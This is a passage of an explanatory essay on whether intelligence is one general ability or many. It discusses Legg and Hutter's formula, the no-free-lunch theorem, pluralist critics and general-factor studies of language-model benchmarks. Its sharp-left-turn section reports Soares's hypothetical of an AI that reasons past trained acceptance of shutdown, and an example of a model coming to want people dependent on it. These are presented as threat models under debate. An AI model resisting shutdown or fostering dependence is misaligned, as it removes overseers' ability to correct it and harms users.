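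The difference grows with the number of places. Among 20 places there are 20 × 19 = 380 one-way trips, which Alice would have to learn one at a time, while a map of the town might show 40 streets. If the council closes a bridge, Beth crosses out one line on her map, but Alice has to relearn every route that used the bridge. A passenger could tell which of them had the map only by asking for a new destination or waiting for a road to close. Researchers have the same trouble with language models, which are trained on so much text that it is often unclear whether a question is new to them.

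Yudkowsky and Soares think that general minds do more of what Beth does, and that some of their mental tools work in many subjects. They therefore suggest judging a mind's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They would call a mind more general if it predicts and steers successfully in a wider range of environments, but they cannot say how to count environments, and they too find this unsatisfying.

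The driving example also can't settle whether realists or pluralists are right. Beth's map is better than Alice's list everywhere in one town, but it doesn't help with French. The skill of reading maps is useful in every town, and some deeper skill may help with both maps and French grammar. Realists think this series of increasingly general skills continues a long way up, and pluralists think it soon runs out.

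### Degrees or a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares think generality comes in degrees, but some writers on LessWrong believe that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. They usually compare general intelligence to Turing completeness. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Every ordinary programming language is Turing-complete, but a pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies is not. Even a system that falls just short of Turing completeness will be unable to do some computations, however much extra time it has.

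The supposed parallel is that people can form a concept of almost anything, from a chess strategy to a stock market, and then use it to make plans. A mind limited to a fixed set of concepts would not be general, however large the set. If this is right, a machine's abilities should increase sharply at some point after it becomes general. It would also be impossible to build a machine that was a brilliant scientist but unable to scheme, because inventing a field of mathematics and inventing a deception would use the same mechanism.

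Other people on the forum doubt that the comparison with Turing completeness helps. Very simple systems can be Turing complete, even a row of black and white squares in which each square keeps changing colour according to a certain rule about itself and its two neighbours. Computers have been Turing complete for decades, and programmers have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without any sudden leap in ability. Defenders of the threshold answer that Turing completeness is only a precondition, and that the threshold itself is a planning process able to use any concept the mind can construct. But a planner might use some new concepts well and others badly, and improve gradually, so a sharp threshold for Turing completeness doesn't imply a sharp one for planning. Turing completeness also assumes unlimited memory and time, while a person can reliably follow only some tens of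 steps of a program in their head.

A sudden rise in ability also doesn't require a threshold in the underlying machinery. Suppose each idea leads, on average, to r further ideas. If r is below 1, one idea produces a total of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) ideas, counting itself. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 2.5 when r is 0.6, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it has no limit when r reaches 1. A steady rise in r would therefore look like slow progress followed by an explosion to someone who counted only the ideas.

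*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results by AI systems, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the speed of quantum computers. Defenders of the threshold can therefore no longer argue, as they could in 2023, that language models have not crossed it because they have produced no scientific breakthroughs. Either these systems have crossed the threshold without the dramatic consequences its defenders expected, or a machine can do original mathematics without crossing it. Defenders do allow for a delay while a newly general mind grows into its abilities. This allowance protects the threshold from refutation, but it also makes the threshold of little use in forecasting, because nobody can detect from outside whether a system has crossed it.

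### The sharp left turn

The best-known prediction based on a common core of ability is the "sharp left turn", which Soares (2022) describes in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some system's abilities will at some point begin to work far outside the situations in which it trained, well enough for it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He does not expect its good behaviour to carry over to these new situations.

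He explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so systems with different starting points develop similar abilities. In his view, nothing comparable pushes a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. This argument applies the orthogonality thesis to training and adds the common-mechanism and transfer claims.

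Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and teaches it to let certain characters remove it from play. The training seems to work, but the system later becomes able to reason about its situation in general and realizes that being switched off would interfere with whatever it is trying to do. Soares expects this reasoning to override the habit it learned in the games.

He draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped animals spread their genes, but our ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to do so. Once people could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. Humans became capable enough to travel to the Moon, but they still did not care about spreading their genes.

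*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, explains the asymmetry in more detail. Suppose a flaw in the training data teaches a model that the answer to a logarithm problem nearly always begins with a 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and a competent model will look for the mistake and fix it. Now suppose another flaw teaches it to enjoy making people dependent on it. This desire doesn't cause an obvious failure like the one in the simulation. If the model examines the desire, it will judge it by the desires it already has, and may see nothing to correct. The asymmetry is convincing, but it matters most when the developers can no longer notice the problem and retrain the model themselves.

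The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects models to give good answers before the turn. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems passing certain levels of ability without a turn, although he can't specify those levels. He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

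Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. Most animals pass on only their genes, and what they have learned dies with them. People also pass on knowledge. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this account, the leap came when people began to pass on learning that had previously been lost, and small changes in brain design had little to do with it. AI developers do not throw away billions of steps of learning after each adjustment, so they cannot produce a similar leap by starting to preserve them. Pope still thinks that AI progress could become very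 fast, for instance if AI systems take over AI research, but he expects breadth to come from broader training data.

If he is right, the argument from falcons and whales is weaker too, because submarines would be evidence more of accumulated culture than of a versatile brain. The argument would still have some force, because culture only helps a brain that can absorb it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn algebra. Pope's title also claims too much. As *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues, explaining one development in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about anything else.

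Steven Byrnes makes a better objection in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had given them new data. Progress requires people to pass ideas on, as Pope says, but also to reject the bad ones and build on the rest. AlphaZero could do this in chess because the rules determine who wins, and in mathematics, software can check proofs. Law and military strategy have no comparable test, so people rely on their own sense of whether an idea is coherent. Byrnes thinks that an AI with that sense could go far beyond human knowledge without waiting for new data. When he wrote, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. The results that Genewein and colleagues list have changed that, but mostly in fields where a machine can check the answer, so they don't show how well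 the same systems would judge ideas in other fields.

### A formula for intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares could not say how to count environments. Legg and Hutter had proposed a way to do it in 2007. They begin with an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn it into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

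Here π is the agent, anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a job. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

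The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of an environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. If all possible problems did count equally, no method would beat any other on average, a result known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, because adding 2 each time is the simplest rule that fits, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next value.

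Deep Blue scores very low because chess, a fairly complex environment, has a small weight and the machine fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that records which actions have worked so far and usually repeats the best one scores higher. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want to measure generality. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights. Preferring simple explanations of the world we live in is different from giving simple worlds the most weight in a test.

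Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Its importance is theoretical: it ranks a thermostat, a mouse, a person and a machine of unknown design on one scale, which makes it the most precise statement of the single-scale claim. Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that would score highest. AIXI considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but no real computer could run it. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, still describes a continuum of machine intelligence that runs past human level to a theoretical endpoint of this kind.

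### Whose simplicity?

The weights can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Agent B expects 0.6 and 0.9. A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.4625, and B scores 0.4125. If the weights are swapped, A scores 0.1625 and B scores 0.525.

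| Weights of the two environments | Agent A (0.9 and 0.1) | Agent B (0.6 and 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 and 1/8 | 0.4625 | 0.4125 |
| 1/8 and 1/2 | 0.1625 | 0.5250 |

The weights can swap because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Describing chess takes many lines in most programming languages, but it would take one word in a language that had "chess" as a built-in command. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, a particular general-purpose computer whose language fixes all the lengths. The choice of machine can change the weights greatly because length is an exponent in the formula. Ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, and in the toy example a difference of two bits reversed the ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little, because switching machines adds at most the length of a program that translates between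 them, which they thought would be small for any reasonable machine. But even a translator of a few hundred bits, which would add little to the length of a million-bit program, can have a large effect on the weights.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the problem has no limit. For an AIXI built with one reference machine, there is an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and the maximum reward forever after any other. Some other reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight. On that machine's scale, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The paper also shows that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine places it arbitrarily close to the top. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped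 to invent, "entirely subjective".

The choice of reference machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI assign a high probability to receiving zero reward for ever if it departs from a certain routine. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as it yields tolerable reward. It never discovers that the prediction is wrong, because testing it would require departing from the routine.

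A bad choice of reference machine does less harm in prediction, because a forecaster sees what happened whether or not the forecast was right. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently bad machine still makes the guaranteed limit on errors arbitrarily large. Young's remedy is to spread weight over all possible machines and shift it towards those that have predicted the data well, so that the average excess error shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. Legg and Hutter's score has no equivalent remedy, because its weights are part of its definition and don't change with experience.

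Excluding perverse machines would require a definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no successful definition. One mathematician looked for an average over all machines, weighted by how easily they imitate one another, and proved that no such average exists. A definition could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but this would still require choosing the standard.

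This is a problem for the claim that intelligence has a single scale, because each reference machine ranks every possible mind, the rankings conflict, and nothing in the mathematics picks out the right one. Limiting comparisons to those that hold under any weighting doesn't solve the problem. Such a comparison would require one agent to do at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent ever beats another in this way, because for every agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else.

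So a claim that one mind is more intelligent than another has to refer to some limited set of environments. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does this with the words "virtually all domains of interest". That is enough for the risk argument, which concerns a machine's performance in our world, where skill at engineering or persuasion is useful regardless of the choice of programming language, and not in hypothetical worlds where its first move brings a penalty. But the scale then measures success in a particular world, so it doesn't rank minds independently of their environment.

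The common-mechanism claim still stands, because the score measures only an agent's results, not how the agent works inside. For the same reason, a high score could not confirm the claim. Leike and Hutter note that a long enough table of memorised moves can score almost as well as AIXI, so Alice would score nearly as well as Beth if she had memorised enough routes.

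## The case that intelligence is many things

Perhaps minds cannot be ranked by intelligence at all if every ranking depends on their surroundings. The technology writer Kevin Kelly took this view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to the old ladder of life, with fish on a low rung, reptiles above them and people at the top. Biologists have replaced the ladder with a branching tree, on which cockroaches have been evolving for as long as humans. He thinks minds branch in the same way, and he challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a horse, a squirrel and a gorilla. Zoologists have many measures of animal cognition but no single one that settles the order. A squirrel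 can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, although people outdo squirrels at most other things.

Kelly chose animals that are hard to rank. A gorilla, a goldfish and a flatworm would be much easier, and so would people and a machine that outdid them at nearly everything. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes this point with baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, and every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these. A reader commented that everyone knows the component skills of a center fielder, while nobody has an agreed list for intelligence. The objection is fair, but it shows only that such comparisons are as good as the list of skills they rely on, not that they are meaningless.

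The chance that one machine beats people at every skill depends on how closely its abilities are linked. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of beating people at each of 20 skills. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 12% chance of beating them at all 20 (0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12). If one underlying improvement raises every skill at once, the figure could be close to 90%. Kelly expects something like independence. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class outdo human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

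He ends the essay by admitting that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in late 2024, he applies the same view to language models and adds that machine intelligence has been increasing very slowly. The claim about slow progress now looks wrong, but his claim about the variety of minds doesn't depend on it.

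### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel hold a more moderate view, which is harder to refute. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they accept that general intelligence exists and define it much as Legg and Hutter do informally. But they reject turning intelligence into a number. Suppose someone lists every kind of mental task, decides how much each one counts, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that another list with other weights will be about as plausible and give a very different result.

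Eyesight is hard to fit into a single measure of intelligence. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of computation, and people do it all day. A measure without eyesight would miss a large part of what brains do, but including it requires somebody to decide how much it should count relative to solving verbal puzzles.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "strange" to mean unlike us. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do, and inwardly familiar if it works by the same mechanisms. Octopuses are stranger than dogs, but both have to find food and mates. AI systems are stranger still, because they did not evolve and have no such needs. Their strengths and weaknesses may therefore be oddly mixed, even within a single subject. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who wait for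 a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is near might be caught off guard. A machine could become better than people at many important things without ever resembling them.

How much the arbitrary weights matter is partly an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge this when they say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. If abilities were strongly correlated, almost any weights would rank minds in the same order. As evidence that the correlation is weak, they cite animals and the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several distinct intelligences. The animals support their case better than Gardner does, because people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, a pattern the general factor reflects.

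### Proteins and laundry

A third group of pluralists argues that even humans lack general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, conclude that humans are bad at chess. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history, is good only in comparison with other people, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better. Walking feels simple to people because it evolved over a long time, yet engineers have found it harder to reproduce than chess. People can't see which abilities they lack, so they mistake a particular set of skills for a general one.

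Goldfeder and colleagues want AI systems to be specialised too. When a model learns several unrelated tasks, the tasks can compete for the same parameters, so that training on one makes the model worse at another. Some large models already send each input to a selected subset of their parameters, which in effect gives them specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues' favourite example of success is AlphaFold, which was built solely to predict the shapes of proteins. They say an AI that does this should not also do an unrelated task such as laundry.

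Kelly makes the same argument with a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs and none of them very well. But this trade-off applies when resources are fixed. A modern phone takes better photographs than most digital cameras on sale in 1995, and it is also a map and a calculator. The best specialised camera today beats the phone, because its makers had the same technology and only one job to design for. Human brains do not gain resources every year as machines can, so a general machine could do worse than a specialised machine at every task and still do better than people at all of them.

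Specialists inside a model don't rule out breadth either. If one system contains a hundred of them and reliably sends each problem to the right one, its users will find it as versatile as a single all-purpose mind. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a very broad goal for the field, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such an AI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. This would not much reassure someone who fears Bostrom's superintelligence. The main differences are that the machine may have to learn a task before excelling at it, and that many systems may do the work instead of one.

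### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper and shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had already said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He explained that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

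Universal intelligence roughly means success across all computable environments, which is what Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Hassabis meant something weaker by general intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that brains and large AI models meet this standard because they approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

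The Turing-machine argument has a respectable basis. Logicians call a method "effective" if it consists of exact instructions that need no insight to follow. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* also requires that a person could carry out the method with only pencil and paper. A patient enough person can therefore execute any computer program. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Kelly made much the same point in 2017. At one step per second, a person would need almost 32 years to carry out a billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second.

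The sliver is tiny. A grid of 8 × 8 squares, each black or white, can show 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion, different pictures. An arbitrary rule for sorting the pictures into two piles has to assign each one separately, so it takes about 18 billion billion bits to write down. A brain that could store a million billion bits would be too small by a factor of about 18,000. But so would any computer with that much memory, and nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, so calling a brain "specialised" in this sense means little more than calling it finite.

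Hassabis's argument has a different weakness. The person with the pencil follows a program that somebody else wrote, whereas a learner has to find the right program from examples, and being able to run every program isn't enough to do that.

Much of the quarrel is about whether to call human intelligence "general". Both men accept that people can learn an impressive range of things, that finite learners must specialise somewhat, and that computers play better chess. In a LessWrong discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a commenter quotes LeCun as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", which most people would call AGI.

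LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about facts. LeCun says that training models to predict text will not lead to humanlike ability, and he calls those who expect AGI within a year or two deluded. Hassabis says today's large models can in principle learn anything. Experiments can provide evidence about this disagreement and about how much performance a system loses for each extra thing it learns, but not about what "general" ought to mean.

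### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues support specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, the result that led Legg and Hutter to give some environments more weight than others. The computer scientist David Wolpert published one version in 1996, for questions with two possible answers. If all possible problems count equally, every learning method is right, on average, in exactly half of the cases outside its training data.

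The proof works by counting. Suppose someone has eaten several plums from a tree, all of them sweet, and has two left. Each of the two is either sweet or sour, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows the number of correct predictions in each.

| Prediction | Both sweet | Only first sweet | Only second sweet | Both sour | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sweet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
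| Only first sweet | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only second sweet | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both sour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every prediction gets one of the two plums right on average. The plums already eaten don't help, because all four worlds are consistent with them. Someone who reasons that the tree must be running out of sweet plums does exactly as well as someone who expects more of the same. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general rule. With k possible labels and u unseen cases, there are k<sup>u</sup> possible worlds, and any given label is right for a given case in k<sup>u−1</sup> of them, or one in k.

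Experience can't teach a learner which kinds of prediction will work on the next problem unless the learner already assumes some connection between that problem and past ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same counting to whole problems, and they illustrate it with a toy version of evolution. Every creature is born with a fixed answer to each of 19 questions, and each question has 19 possible answers. Each day the creatures face one question, and those that answer it wrongly die. If the original population contains every possible set of answers in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days have only a one in 19 chance of surviving a new question on the fourth. Natural selection can produce creatures that are good at answering new questions only if some sets of answers were more common than others to begin with.

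The obvious reply is that some possible worlds are more likely than others. If there is a 70% chance that both plums are sweet and a 10% chance of each of the other three outcomes, then predicting that each plum is sweet is right 80% of the time, and predicting that each is sour is right 20% of the time. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) develop this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by asking how far a program can compress the data. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length has a description that is ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Almost every possible dataset is therefore noise, which no method could learn to predict. Real datasets compress well, so the theorem averages almost entirely over problems that don't occur in practice.

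Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even on data very different from the kind they were designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained a small network of a type developed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are usually related. The network learned to predict the labels well, even though the positions of the pixels in these images meant nothing. In another test, they used the language model GPT-2 with random parameters and no training to generate sequences made up of two symbols. Simple repeating sequences came up far more often than they would have by chance.

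So some preference for simplicity exists before training, and it helps in more than one domain. This modestly supports the common-mechanism claim. It shows that a design meant for photographs can learn from tables, but not that it learns from them as well as a design meant for tables. The pluralist view requires only that the design meant for tables does better on them.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that real data have structure, but they ask what the data are simple relative to. The length of a description depends on the language, which was also the problem with Legg and Hutter's weights. Pointing to the datasets people have met so far is another appeal to past experience. They propose favouring whatever can be described briefly using the information one already has. For instance, a few words are enough to refer someone to *Hamlet* if they own a copy, but without one they would need the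 full text. Their ideal predictor favours short programs with access to everything the observer has, and they prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code already contains extra information about the answers. The ideal predictor is impossible to compute, so it serves as a standard for judging real learners.

None of this favours specialists over generalists. The theorem shows that nobody can learn without assumptions, and it applies equally to narrow and broad learners. Averaged over all possible worlds, an expert on plums also scores 50% on plums she has not tasted. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a learner succeeds by fitting its problems, but how many kinds of problem one set of assumptions can fit depends on how much the problems have in common, and we can't find that out by counting possible worlds. They add that a machine that divided a finite amount of energy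 among infinitely many tasks would have none for any of them. This is true, but nobody needs a machine to do infinitely many tasks. Tasks that share some structure also don't each need a separate share of the energy, just as Beth doesn't need a new map for each address.

### Skill and the speed of learning

When people call a system intelligent, they may mean that it is good at tasks or that it learns them quickly. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet separated these two meanings and chose the second, defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks (quoted in Goldfeder and colleagues). His measure accounts for what was built into the system, how much experience it has had, and how far it must go beyond that experience.

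Suppose two people reach the same level of skill at chess, one after 200 hours of practice and the other after 5,000. By Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, at least at chess, unless she had already spent years playing something similar. The distinction between skill and intelligence matters for AI because developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more practice. A program that has played millions of games may play very well and still learn slowly.

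The pluralists disagree about Chollet's definition. Goldfeder and colleagues say their ideal is closest to his and propose to measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. They object only to his calling human intelligence "general", even "in a limited sense", and to his wish to use people as the benchmark. Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe in general intelligence, also want to judge a mind by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. So LeCun and two people he would call doomers more or less agree about what to measure.

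Chilson and Schwitzgebel count both skill and adaptability as intelligence. They compare the two to what psychologists call crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skills) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning about new problems), and they see no principled way to weigh one against the other. Measuring only learning speed avoids that problem but still requires deciding how much each subject counts. For example, one system might learn French in 100 hours and Go in 400, while another takes 400 hours for French and 100 for Go. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their measure to tasks that have "utility", but they leave others to decide which tasks qualify.

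### Odd failures and excellent scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this matters in practice for how people test AI. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no human notices, yet an image-recognition program that was right about the original now gives an absurd answer. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these programs respond consistently to real features of the images that human eyes don't pick up. This counts against the view, common among critics, that such failures prove the program never understood what it was looking at. The program uses an unfamiliar method that usually gives the same answer as ours and occasionally gives a very different one.

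A bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks great ability elsewhere. People see lines of equal length as unequal when the lines have arrowheads on their ends, and nobody concludes that humans are stupid. One mistake that no child would make might be enough to place a machine below a child if intelligence lay on a single scale. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake reveals a blind spot of unknown size. A failure is still evidence that the machine can't do the task it failed. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, so enough blind spots in important areas would disqualify a machine, however brilliant it was elsewhere.

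The same reasoning applies to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. When a person does that, it is reasonable to expect them to be good at other mental work too, because psychologists have measured correlations between these abilities in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we can't assume the correlations hold in a system with a different architecture and history. An excellent score shows that the machine is good at that sort of test. Whether it also predicts the machine's other abilities depends on whether those abilities are correlated in machines, which researchers can check by giving many models many tests.

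## Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman described the positive correlations between mental tests that psychologists now summarise with the general factor. Others have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests and populations. Researchers can look for it in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

The result matters for the single-scale claim, because the arbitrary choice of weights makes little difference if abilities are strongly correlated. It is less informative about the common-mechanism claim, because abilities can rise together for several reasons.

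### How to calculate a general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 when the scores rise together perfectly, 0 when one score doesn't help predict the other, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Spearman found that the correlations between mental tests were positive, and he explained them with a single quantity he called g, for general intelligence.

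A common way to calculate such a quantity is principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much the test-takers differ. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on until none is left.

Suppose people take three tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. We first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, for a total of 3. Nothing distinguishes the tests, so the first component gives them equal weights. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise we could inflate the variance just by choosing bigger weights, so each weight is 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is then one third of 3 + 6 × 0.8. The 3 comes from the tests themselves, and the 6 from the three pairs, each of which counts twice. The result is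 2.6, which is 87% of the total. For k tests that all have a correlation of r with one another, the same reasoning gives:

first component's share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

| Correlation between tests | 3 tests | 10 tests | 30 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 53% | 37% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 81% |

The first component's share of the variance shrinks towards r as the number of tests grows. Even when k tests are unrelated, the share is 1/k, or 25% for four tests. A high percentage from a handful of tests is therefore less impressive than the same percentage from a dozen. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

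### A factor without a common cause

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without it. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test uses a random 80 of them. Any two tests will have about 64 abilities in common, so their correlation will be about 64/80, or 0.8. Because of this overlap, three such tests produce a first component with a share of 87%, as before, even though nobody in this example has any general ability.

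According to mutualism, a more recent theory, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child who reads well picks up more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. After some years, children who are ahead in one ability tend to be ahead in the other.

Thomson could still accept g as a statistical summary, as Krakauer notes. In the same way, a consumer price index can describe how the prices of bread, rent and petrol often rise together, but it does not cause the rise.

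Thomson's explanation fits language models well. A typical benchmark question requires a model to read English, recall facts, follow instructions and put the answer in the right format. A model that is bad at following instructions will lose marks in both history and chemistry.

### One factor in hundreds of models

The pattern that Spearman found in people is at least as strong in AI models. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. As Krakauer recounts, they preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled accumulated knowledge, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

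Studies of newer models give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models and six kinds of creative task, including storytelling, and found a single factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variance. That factor remained after a statistical adjustment for fluid reasoning, so the models' creative scores share something besides general problem-solving skill.

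Krakauer's figure of 90% is the largest and comes from the smallest sample, 19 models tested on five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the general factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
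| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The share rises down the table as the number of tests falls, and some of that rise is the arithmetic of the formula.

The research group Epoch AI uses this pattern to merge 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch works out how hard each benchmark is from the models that have scores on several. In the same way, we could compare two runners who never met if enough other people had raced against both. A model gets a higher index score by doing better on harder benchmarks.

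Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index gave a lower figure, with the first component capturing about half the variance. The exact share is uncertain because many scores were missing and had to be estimated from similar models. All the large benchmark weights in that component were positive.

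The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, hence the joke in the title. Anthropic had focused on programming and models that act as agents, so this component probably reflects the company's priorities.

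### Why everything could rise at once

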